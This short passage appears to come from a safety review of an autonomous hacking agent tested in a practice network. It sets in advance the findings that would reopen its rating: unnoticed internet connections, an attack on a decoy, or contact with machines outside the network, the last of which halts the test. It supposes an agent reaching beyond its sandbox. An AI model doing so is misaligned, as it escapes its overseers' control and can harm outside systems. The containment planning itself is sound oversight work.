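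Last, the reviewer should ask what would change the rating and get the answer in writing in advance. The developer of the hacking agent estimates that 2% of its campaigns have an unnoticed internet connection. If that is right, the chance of finding four or more in 40 campaigns is less than 1%, so it would be sensible to redo the estimate if four are found. One attack on the decoy should also reopen the entry. If an agent contacts any machine outside the practice network, the test should stop until someone from another team has found out why, so that the person on call at night doesn't have to decide whether it matters.
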